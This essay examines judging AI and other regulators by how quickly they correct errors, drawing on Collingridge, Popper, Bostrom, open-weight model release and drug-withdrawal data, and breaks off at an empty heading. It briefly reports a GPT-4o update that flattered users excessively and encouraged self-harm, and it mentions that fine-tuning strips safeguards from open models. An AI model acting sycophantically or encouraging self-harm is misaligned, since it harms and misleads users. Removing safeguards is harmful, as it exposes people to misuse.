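# Judging AI governance by how fast it corrects its mistakes

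## What does it mean to judge a regulator by how fast it corrects mistakes?

Judging a regulator by how fast it corrects mistakes means measuring how long each mistake does harm before the regulator finds and fixes it, rather than counting the mistakes. Regulators of a new technology have to decide what to allow before anyone has much experience of it, and some of their decisions turn out badly. The standard has no single founding text. Its parts come from political philosophy, the study of public administration, the 1970s dispute over nuclear power, and above all David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. The standard is an obvious fit for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems change faster than most of the rules that govern them.

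Suppose a health agency consults for three years on a rule for AI software that reads mammograms. The finished rule has forty requirements, and thirty-nine prove sound. The other makes a radiologist re-read every scan that the software has cleared. At first the second readings catch tumours. Then the software improves, and the second readings find almost nothing but take up so much of the radiologists' time that women with suspicious scans wait weeks longer for a diagnosis. A hospital study shows this two years later. The agency takes another three years to amend the rule, and hospitals take a year after that to change their staffing and contracts. The agency does well if judged by how many of its requirements were sound, but poorly if judged by how fast the mistake was corrected, because diagnoses were delayed for six years.

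A hastier agency might have issued the same forty requirements after three months, got five of them wrong and corrected each within six months. It would have made five times as many errors, but they would have lasted at most thirty months in all, against seventy-two. If every error does the same harm per month, the hastier agency does less than half the damage. The comparison depends heavily on that assumption, because an error that kills people in its first week leaves an irrecoverable loss, the part of the damage that no later change to the rule can undo.

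### Errors, lags and corrections

A regulatory error is a rule, an approval or a decision not to act that does more harm than an available alternative would have done. Calling something an error in this sense does not imply that anyone was at fault. The second-reading requirement was sensible when the agency wrote it and became an error when better software arrived. A harmful rule is not an error if every available alternative would have done more harm.

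Regulators can make two kinds of error. Over-restriction means forbidding or burdening what they should allow, as the second-reading requirement came to do. Under-restriction means allowing what they should stop, as the agency would have done if it had approved software that misses tumours in dense breast tissue. A regulator that hurries to fix one kind of error can easily commit the other.

Correction time is the sum of three lags. The detection lag runs from when an error starts to do harm until there is good public evidence of it, which took two years in the mammogram case. The decision lag runs from that evidence to a formal decision to change course, which took another three years. The effect lag runs from that decision until the harm stops, which took hospitals one more year. Separating the lags is useful because they need different remedies. Better monitoring would have brought the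 hospital study forward, but it would not have shortened the three years of amendment.

A regulator's average correction time can make it look better than it is, because the average leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. An agency that never checked its own rules and acted only when a scandal forced it to might still have an excellent average. A fair record therefore also includes known errors still in force, how long each has lasted so far, and how hard the agency looks for others.

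Speed also has no value if the change is in the wrong direction. Reversing a decision is a correction only if the evidence shows that the decision was mistaken. A new government that scraps its predecessor's AI rules in its first week has acted very quickly, but it may have removed good rules.

### Popper, Lindblom and Wildavsky

The standard's earliest source is a theory of democracy. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists since Plato had asked the wrong question, which was who should rule. In 1945 he hoped to replace it with the question of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence, and he restated that question in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (Popper, 1988). He did not think that majorities usually choose well, and he thought it "hard, if not impossible, to construct a constitution that safeguards against mistakes",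 so he valued the vote chiefly as a way to remove bad rulers.

Applied to regulation, Popper's argument shifts attention from how good the first decision was to how easily it can be undone. The analogy is imperfect, though. Elections remove people, and a mistaken rule can outlast the government that made it. Popper complained in passing that civil servants are very difficult to hold accountable, and most regulators are civil servants. He also wanted it to be possible to dismiss governments peacefully, but said much less about how quickly this should happen.

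Popper's advice on making policy is more relevant here. He recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering, which means reforming one institution at a time, step by step, and "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", in a passage quoted by Econlib. Part of his reason was that this makes errors easier to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that when a government changes many institutions at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. Planners with enough power to remake a whole society also tend to silence criticism, which keeps them from learning about their own mistakes.

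The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander accepts much of this but thinks Popper offered a false choice between single repairs and total reconstruction. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, points out that some problems are so connected that solving one worsens another. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which each combination of policies is a point on a landscape and its height shows how well society does under it. Someone who takes only small uphill steps will stop at the nearest peak, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. Similarly, a regulator can fix each of its rules promptly and still miss an error in how they combine. For example, a licensing rule and a liability rule might each be reasonable alone but together keep every small firm out of the market.

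Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued for small steps because officials can work out only so much. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. An administrator using the comprehensive method would rank every relevant value, list every possible policy from strict central control to a completely free market, and calculate which policy best served all those values. The administrator could instead start with one plain goal, keeping prices level, and perhaps a few others, and disregard most other values for the time being. Lindblom called this second method successive limited comparisons, and officials using it choose goals and analyze policies at the same time, according to *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah course notes.

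Small steps limit the harm of each mistake and make it easier to reverse. Lindblom also relied on the people affected by a policy to keep adjusting to one another. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this process helps prevent the worst blunders of central planning. They concede that the approach is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to require large and urgent action.

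Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, applied the argument to risk. On 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote to *American Scientist* to defend an article in which he had called avoiding all risk the highest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) accused his opponents of wanting to replace trial and error with a rule that allowed no trials without guarantees against error. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people use them, find the faults and fix them. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected.

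Wildavsky divided ways of coping with danger into anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, and resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He wanted a balance because relying on resilience alone would overwhelm the capacity to respond, but he admitted that the principles for striking that balance were far from evident. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had named difficulties from which a society could not recover as one case where anticipation has to come first.

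The logic of Wildavsky's letter applies to rules as well as reactors, although he was arguing against over-restriction in the nuclear dispute and readers have some reason to see the letter as a case for letting industry proceed. A regulator that must prove a rule will work before issuing it can never learn through trial and error which rules work.

### Collingridge on decisions that are easy to correct

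Collingridge published his best-known idea, the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but no one could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these problems but found change very hard.

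Most writers who cite Collingridge discuss his dilemma but neglect his advice on how to decide in ignorance, a habit that Genus and Stirling set out to remedy. That advice is the closest thing the literature has to a theory of correction speed. Collingridge argued that because nobody can forecast the effects of a new technology, people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little harm while it lasts, and if they can end that harm quickly and at little expense.

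Discovering a mistake quickly means having a short detection lag, and ending its costs quickly requires short decision and effect lags. Collingridge also considers expense, which correction time alone leaves out. Genus and Stirling report that he uses "control cost" to mean the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Croy uses the same term for the cost of keeping a decision correctable. A regulator may have to spend more on keeping decisions correctable, for instance by funding constant monitoring, to spend less on remedies.

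A government worried about AI systems that give legal advice could found a licensing office with its own examiners and test laboratories. Or it could make providers report complaints every month and let a minister restrict any system with a bad record. If the worry proves groundless, the government can drop the reporting duty and lose very little. It can't recover the money it spent on laboratories, and firms that have paid for licences will want the office to stay and keep out their competitors. For this reason, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. But if the worry was justified, some clients will take bad advice under the reporting duty before there are enough complaints for the minister to act.

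Correction also gets harder with time. Collingridge called this entrenchment. As other technologies come to depend on a technology, changing it means changing many others. Rules can become entrenched in much the same way, as companies hire compliance staff, auditors build a business on the required audits, and courts decide cases on the wording.

Some errors produce evidence that seems to support them. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks correct. The planners see only the danger of building too little and have no occasion to learn that efficiency would have been cheaper. The detection lag could then last as long as the policy does.

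Collingridge listed other things that slow correction. One is competition, because rival firms or countries can become so intent on perfecting one design that they stop considering others. Another is the dogmatism of experts who have a stake in an established technology, especially where secrecy protects their facts or one side can pay for most of the expertise. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The last is scale. Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which all had long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Such projects may be cheap to run per unit if they were the right choice, but abandoning a mistaken one is slow and expensive.

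Croy objects that this advice needs the very forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. Correctability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or the damage that monitoring would prevent. Croy says that a developer who knew nothing about the future might as well choose at random, while one who knew something would still have to predict that the mistakes will be bad enough to justify paying for flexibility. He would settle for having some correctable options among those under development. His objection is a good one against expensive flexibility, but it is weaker against cheap precautions, such as publishing complaints or setting a date to review a rule, because a regulator can justify these with a very rough guess about future errors.

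Controlling new technologies has also proved easier since the 1970s than the dilemma would suggest. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can predict a new engine's emissions without knowing everything about the engine. Aviation and nuclear power are less predictable, but a limited number of competent operators manage the risk, and they can add layers of protection and learn from small failures. The article finds diffuse and weakly defined capabilities harder to control, and AI fits that description fairly well.

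Even successful regulation looks different when judged by speed. According to the same article, deaths from respiratory illness due to US coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. Regulators did reduce the harm from a known hazard, but it was still killing thousands of people a year while they did so.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Nobody can time a regulator's correction until someone judges that a rule is doing harm, and Collingridge left it unclear who should make that judgment. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in it. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to determine in advance who those people are, how to include them, or how to give them real influence against stronger interests. The idea of regulatory error has the same problem, because nobody can say whether a rule does more harm than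 its alternative without first settling whose losses count.

This matters little where people want the same thing. Everyone in the mammogram case wants early diagnosis, so the waiting times mostly settle the argument. But suppose a city bans its police from using face recognition, and good studies show that the ban leaves some burglaries unsolved and also stops the police from tracking residents in the street. The police chief and a civil liberties group agree on these facts, but the chief thinks the ban is too restrictive, while the group thinks it is working and accepted from the start that some burglaries would go unsolved. If the council lifts the ban after four years, the chief will count that as a correction made four years late, and the group will count it as a new error.

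Popper's method also has trouble with such cases. It can test whether a policy achieves its aim, but Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that it has no rational account of how to choose the aim, because Popper separated facts from decisions so strictly. Popper did suggest that politics should aim to reduce suffering, reasoning that people agree about suffering more readily than about happiness. That helps with deaths and injuries, but not much with the face recognition ban, where both burglary victims and people under surveillance can say that they suffer.

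Collingridge hoped that opposing experts might reach agreement by appealing to background values, but Genus and Stirling reply that people contest those values too. Collingridge also thought that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes would stop one group from declaring errors to suit itself. But they would also let any group lengthen the decision lag, so giving every group a fair say conflicts with correcting mistakes quickly.

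A partial way to identify a regulator's mistakes is to test each rule first against the purpose its makers gave for it and against harms that its supporters also regard as harms. If a rule fails this test, even its supporters have reason to call it an error, and the time the regulator takes to fix it is a fair measure of performance. If people disagree about what the rule should achieve, a repeal is better described as a reversal, and its speed is not evidence of competence or incompetence. The test is imperfect because many laws have several purposes, and officials can pick the one that makes them look best.

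### How rules change in the United States and the European Union

The law is clearer about who may change a rule, and the procedures it requires cause much of the decision lag. In the United States, Congress passes statutes and leaves much of the detail to agencies. To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The White House reviews the most significant rules. An agency must usually repeat these steps to amend or repeal a rule, and a court can strike down either the rule or its repeal for bad reasoning or a missed step. An agency can move faster by skipping the comment period for good cause, such as an emergency, and it can withdraw non-binding guidance through a much simpler process. A president can take as little as a day to revoke an executive order, which directs the government's own departments.

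In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must normally agree on the text. Changing a law requires repeating this process. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive needs national laws to carry it out, which can lengthen the effect lag. Many EU laws let the Commission fill in or update technical details through delegated and implementing acts, without reopening the law. Courts in both systems can annul an unlawful rule, but a lawful rule that does more harm than good stays in force until the body that made it, or one with power over that body, acts.

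## When does fast correction beat making fewer mistakes?

Correcting mistakes quickly beats making fewer of them when most of the harm from a mistake builds up over time. It does worse when much of the harm happens at once and no later decision can undo it. The hastier health agency in the mammogram example came out ahead because every error did the same harm each month and none did anything permanent. A short formula shows what happens when those assumptions change. It is an illustration with hypothetical numbers and comes from no published study:

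**yearly loss = n × (h × T + K)**

Here n is the number of errors a regulator makes in a year, h is the harm each error does per month, T is the correction time in months, and K is the irrecoverable loss per error. Harm and loss could be measured in money, injuries or anything else that people can add up.

K covers only the damage that would have been just as large however quickly the regulator acted, not every irreversible loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Women who waited for a diagnosis don't get those weeks back when the agency drops its rule, but their waiting belongs under h × T because an earlier correction would have shortened it.

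### Comparing a fast body with a deliberative one

A fast-moving body can act in days or weeks by executive decision, while a deliberative one must first consult, give reasons and win several approvals. Suppose the fast body makes 6 errors a year and corrects each in 3 months, while the deliberative body makes 2 a year and takes 24 months to correct each. Every error does 10 units of harm a month until it is corrected.

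If K is zero, the fast body loses 6 × 10 × 3 = 180 units a year and the deliberative body loses 2 × 10 × 24 = 480. The fast body makes three times as many errors but does less than half the damage. It would have to make 16 errors a year to match the deliberative body's losses.

If each error also does some permanent damage, K, the fast body suffers it six times a year and the deliberative body twice, so each unit of K cuts the fast body's lead of 300 by four. The lead is gone when K reaches 75, which is as much harm as an ordinary error does in seven and a half months. If K is 200, the fast body suffers 1,380 units of harm a year and the deliberative body 880.

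An error's monthly harm may also grow until the regulator corrects it, for instance because more hospitals buy a faulty product each month, or because of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Suppose monthly harm grows by 10% a month, continuously compounded. An error's total harm after T months is then (h ÷ 0.1) × (e^(0.1T) − 1), where e is about 2.718. The fast body's yearly loss rises only from 180 to about 210, because it stops each error before the harm grows much. The deliberative body's loss rises from 480 to about 2,005, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the second year of each error. The deliberative body does better only if K exceeds about 449.

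Speed looks much less attractive if the fast body also withdraws rules that were working. In the steady-harm case, it might wrongly scrap 5 sound rules each year and restore each one after 6 months. If each missing rule causes 10 units of harm a month, these reversals add 5 × 10 × 6 = 300 units a year, which cancels the fast body's lead. Any permanent damage would then put it behind.

| Assumption | Fast body's loss at K = 0 | Deliberative body's loss at K = 0 | Value of K above which the deliberative body does better |
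|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | 180 | 480 | 75 |
| Harm grows 10% a month | about 210 | about 2,005 | about 449 |
| Steady harm, and the fast body wrongly withdraws 5 sound rules | 480 | 480 | 0 |

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real regulator, so we cannot tell from the numbers whether fast bodies are better in practice. Someone who favours speed has to show that fast bodies correct errors sooner, and also that they rarely scrap good rules and that their errors do little permanent damage.

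### What the formula leaves out

Like an average correction time, the formula leaves out undiscovered errors. If the fast body made one more error a year and it stayed hidden for 30 months, that error would add 300 units and eliminate its lead. Thirty months is short by historical standards. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, reports that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. The European Environment Agency put long-term monitoring and research into early warnings second among its twelve lessons from hazards that governments recognised late.

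The formula also adds up errors as if each occurred alone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that when a few freely downloadable AI models underlie a large share of applications, one flaw can cause failures in many products together. Suppose a regulator approves one of these models despite a flaw and, in a separate decision, excuses small firms from reporting incidents. Either error might be tolerable alone, but together they do more harm than the sum of the two, because the missing reports would have exposed the flaw.

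Finally, a total does not show who bears the losses. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and fall on the public at large. A fast regulator might keep its yearly loss low but try out every new AI system on disability benefit claims, so that all six of its errors fell on the people making those claims. They would have a fair complaint even if the total was lower than under any other arrangement.

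### Errors that leave nobody to correct them

The main objection to the speed standard is that K has no upper limit. In the worst case, an error leaves nobody alive to correct it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called an existential risk global and terminal, unlike a stolen car, which is personal and endurable. An existential risk would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

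He argues that people learned to cope with dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened often and survivors could change their habits. Humanity survived even the world wars and could learn from them. With an existential disaster, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention. He gives two reasons to expect that they will do too little. Institutions and attitudes that developed around other risks may not suit this one, and every country benefits from prevention whether or not it contributes.

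A clean record offers little reassurance here. Bostrom observes that even if life on most Earth-like planets died out early, anyone able to ask about it would be living on a planet where life survived. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide on the evidence they have at the time. A record of correction times would leave out that test, because the feared harm did not occur and there was no error to correct. It would also leave out any other reckless gamble that happened to succeed.

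The formula can include such risks if K stands for an average. If a catastrophe would do a million units of harm, and each error has about a one in 13,000 chance of causing one, the average K rises to 75, which is enough to cancel the fast body's lead. But nobody can learn so small a chance from experience. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced this problem in 1982, when it proposed that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the ordinary risk of accidental death for people living nearby. An industry of a hundred reactors would have needed hundreds of years of operation to show that it met the goal. The alternative was to calculate the risk by listing every sequence of faults that could lead to disaster, but the result would be wrong if the analysts had missed one.

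One reply to Bostrom, published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that he treats risk only as a threat and never as an opportunity. It also argues that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. This does little to support trial and error for dangers on this scale, because K would still be enormous even though the claim may well be true and survivors could at least write better rules.

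### Publishing a model's weights

Much smaller decisions can also be irreversible, and AI regulators already face one. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter a copy. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish private weights later but cannot make them private again once they are published.

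OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can correct mistakes more fully in some of its models than in others. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could stop offering it but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

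A developer can act within hours and still be too late. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and then took it down. In a 16 April post reproduced by Android Authority, they explained that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. But several people had already downloaded the model and put copies on other sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft cannot recall those copies, so the effect lag has no end even though the decision lag was a matter of hours. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so the release may have done no lasting harm, but a dangerous model would have been just as impossible to recall.

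Open models are also hard to repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but the developer of an open one cannot guarantee that anyone will install the update. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues write that people have made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. So if a regulator allows open models to be published and later changes its mind, it can protect the public only from those that are still unpublished.

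Publishing a model's weights is not always a mistake. Published weights let outside researchers inspect a model, let hospitals run it without sending patients' records elsewhere, and help people adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Publication also adds little irrecoverable loss if similar weights are already in circulation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested practical biological knowledge that could be misused, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Two published Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. Publishing the first model with a dangerous ability requires the most caution.

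### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. The planner can build on preserved land later but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the planner expects to learn more, preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists named quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

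Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. They overlook that they could use later information, but only if they have not already cut down the trees.

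Suppose, as a made-up example, that publishing a model's weights would bring 20 units of benefit in each of two years. There is a 30% chance that it would also help criminals do 100 units of harm in the second year, and a year of testing would reveal whether it would. Publishing at once is worth 40 − 30 = 10 units on average, so a regulator who checks only whether the average is positive will allow it. Waiting for the tests is better. It gives up the first year's 20 units, but the regulator then allows publication only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 units on average.

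All 14 units come from the tests. Without the tests, publication in the second year would be worth 20 − 30 = −10, and the regulator would do best never to allow it. If the developer could instead offer the same benefits through its own servers, it could start at once and shut the model down if the tests went badly. That would be worth 20 + 14 = 34, more than twice as much as waiting. The speed standard suits closed models much better than open ones because the decision to offer them can be corrected.

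The argument doesn't always favour delay. If the chance of danger were 20%, publishing at once would be worth 20 and waiting only 16. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that waiting loses benefits and can miss a window of opportunity, and that it helps only if the decision-maker will know more later or the action will become more beneficial. The post also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, since some effects fade by themselves. People may well stop using an old model when better ones appear, but its ability to help a criminal would not fade in the same way.

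The theory also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that Henry's effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A regulator that cites option value to justify a delay should be able to say what it expects to learn in that time, and how.

### Caution can do lasting harm too

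Restrictions can also cause losses that no later decision repairs. Someone who dies while a regulator delays a useful treatment does not benefit if the regulator later approves it. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, for instance when people buy equipment that has only one use. Bostrom himself counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk, and imagines a misguided world government that uses surveillance to stop technological progress forever. But he thought this kind of disaster much less likely than sudden extinction, and said it should not dominate people's thinking.

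His ranking seems reasonable for most AI rules. If a country bans the publication of certain model weights and lifts the ban a year later, it loses a year of benefits. That loss may include deaths, but it stops growing when the ban ends. The same reasoning would not apply to a permanent ban that no country could escape, because the loss would keep growing.

Precautionary rules can themselves become mistakes. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of the Delaney Clause, an American law that forbade adding any amount of a cancer-causing substance to food, whatever the benefits. As laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces, they could find something objectionable in virtually all food, and the clause became unworkable. Officials could have asked Congress to correct it, but they mostly ignored it instead, and manufacturers went on using saccharin and nitrites, which were suspected carcinogens.

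Excessive caution in one place can also lead to deaths elsewhere. The same book reproduces estimates of what various American safety measures cost per life saved. Highway safety programmes cost $140,000, and one type of nuclear reactor equipment cost $3 billion. Such estimates are rough, but the second figure is more than 20,000 times the first, so moving money from reactors to roads would almost certainly have saved more people.

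Wildavsky's point about trials also applies here, because a ban prevents the experience that might show it to be unnecessary. *How much precaution is wise* (2019) defends trial and error in governance, along with flexible tools such as guidance and agreed best practices. But it accepts that many circumstances, such as genetic editing, will still call for controls in advance.

### Strict limits first, then learning

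Morone and Woodhouse offer a way to combine some benefits of both approaches. They argue that trial and error works well when the effects of errors are bearable and intelligible evidence about them arrives fairly soon after a policy begins. Where a technology doesn't meet these conditions, they advise regulators to create them, first by limiting how much damage an error can do, then by testing, watching what happens and adjusting the limits.

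The model case is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria might escape and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, through physical barriers and the use of organisms unlikely to establish themselves outside a laboratory. Researchers then tested worst cases, mainly with the most common laboratory strain of bacteria. As the results came in, the agency relaxed its rules step by step, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

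Some critics suspected the agency and the scientists of playing down the danger. Morone and Woodhouse were not persuaded, but they conceded that this was the easiest of their five cases, because researchers could contain and test the hazard. Nuclear power was harder because a meltdown can follow many courses, and even a deliberate one would have taught engineers about only a few. Regulators also tended to tighten their rules over the years.

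The book also suggests trying several approaches at once when evidence comes slowly. During the Second World War, American officials did not have time to test methods of enriching uranium one at a time, so they pursued several at once. AI regulators could similarly try different rules in different places at the same time, provided that a failure in any one place would be bearable.

The nearest equivalent in AI is to release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer can give people partial access, watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness and would base each decision on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting. The OECD gives similar advice on hydrogen fuel, recommending a stepwise and experimental approach to its less familiar risks. A *Science* article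 on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, also called for "off ramps rather than barricades", according to The Hastings Center's *“Off Ramps Rather than Barricades” in Governance of Emerging Technologies*.

AI is probably a harder case than recombinant DNA. A biologist could test the organism that might escape, whereas someone who downloads a model can train it further and give it abilities it lacked when the developer tested it. Testers therefore have to imitate a determined misuser, and they may miss some methods. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower warning levels for dangerous abilities if they plan to publish the weights, because they will have no other safeguard.

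The speed standard works well for errors that do bearable harm while they last, show up in time for someone to act, and are within the regulator's power to stop. The mammogram rule was one such error, and a badly drafted reporting duty would be another. If an error could kill very large numbers of people or make a dangerous capability permanently available, the regulator should try to prevent it, even if that means deciding slowly and sometimes forbidding things that would have been safe.

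Correction time still matters for preventive rules. Suppose a regulator bans developers from publishing a class of weights, or makes them wait between models, and good tests later show that the danger was imaginary. Each month the regulator then takes to relax the rule adds to its correction time, as with any other mistake.

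## How long do drug regulators take to withdraw a mistaken approval?

Drug regulators usually take years to withdraw a mistaken approval, and often do so long after evidence against the drug becomes public. Their record is the best-measured of any regulator's because approvals, first reported deaths, failed trials and withdrawals all have dates. Researchers can therefore separate the time taken to discover a mistake from the time taken to act on it.

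A regulator can be wrong about a drug's safety or its efficacy (whether it works). An unsafe drug injures people directly, while patients who take an ineffective one pay for it, put up with its side effects and may miss a better treatment. Approving either kind of drug is under-restriction. The opposite mistake, refusing a good drug, has no withdrawal date, so researchers cannot use studies of withdrawals to measure how quickly regulators correct it.

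### Drugs that caused deaths

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, found 95 prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn between 1950 and 2013 at least partly because patients had died. For each drug, they recorded the dates of its launch, the first report of a death, and its first withdrawal in any country.

Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death. Another 15% did so in the second year, and 47% took more than two years. The average delay was 4 years when the deaths occurred at normal doses and 13 years when they followed overdoses.

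The more recently a drug was launched, the sooner someone reported a death. But the gap between that report and the withdrawal did not shrink in sixty years. The detection lag appears to have fallen, and the decision lag appears unchanged. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that detection improved because doctors now treat more patients with each new drug and report suspected reactions to large international databases.

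The evidence for faster detection is weaker than it looks. The data end in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the study only if it caused a death and left the market within about eight years. Recent launches were therefore bound to show short gaps between launch and death. The same bias should have made the gap between death and withdrawal look shorter too, but that gap didn't shrink, so the finding that regulators got no quicker at acting is more reliable.

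The first reported death is also an early point to start timing a decision, because one death may be a coincidence. The evidence for withdrawal came from case reports, which describe individual patients, in 79 of the 95 cases, and from randomised comparisons in only eight. Regulators probably spent part of those years finding out whether the drug had caused the deaths.

Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that an agency could suspend a drug as soon as it hears of a death and decide later whether to bring it back. This has worked at least once, with natalizumab, which left the market temporarily after deaths and returned with safeguards. But suspending drugs on thin evidence would take good ones away from patients, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which decision was right. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999.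 Unless the facts changed in between, Sweden was wrong at least once. The evidence on fenoterol, an asthma drug, is clearer, because asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after it left the market.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Most of the good data on efficacy come from the accelerated approval programme, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created in 1992. It lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If they do not, the FDA can withdraw the indication, which is the permission to market the drug for that disease. The drug often stays on sale for other diseases.

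Under the programme, the FDA accepts more mistaken approvals so that patients can get drugs sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that beneficial drugs reach patients about three years sooner than they otherwise would. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how fast the FDA removes the drugs that turn out not to work.

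Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 still had no final decision. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years.

Not all 31 withdrawals corrected a proven mistake. Twelve followed a finding that the drug had no benefit, ten followed concerns about safety or efficacy, and nine occurred because the company had produced no confirmatory data. Those nine drugs may have worked, but the FDA had approved them on the condition that further studies would test whether they did, so it had good reason to want them withdrawn.

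Slow confirmatory trials account for much of the delay. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that the FDA typically allowed companies three and a half years to finish these trials. Of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Among trials for diseases other than cancer, 15 of 16 were late.

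Starting the confirmatory trial before approval seems to speed up withdrawal. In the study of 167 indications, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. Drugs that went on to regular approval also got there faster, in 2.8 years rather than 5.6. Some of this difference may arise because companies start trials earlier for drugs they believe in. But recruiting patients is also harder once a drug is on sale, because they can get it without joining a trial and risking a placebo.

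### Are withdrawals getting faster?

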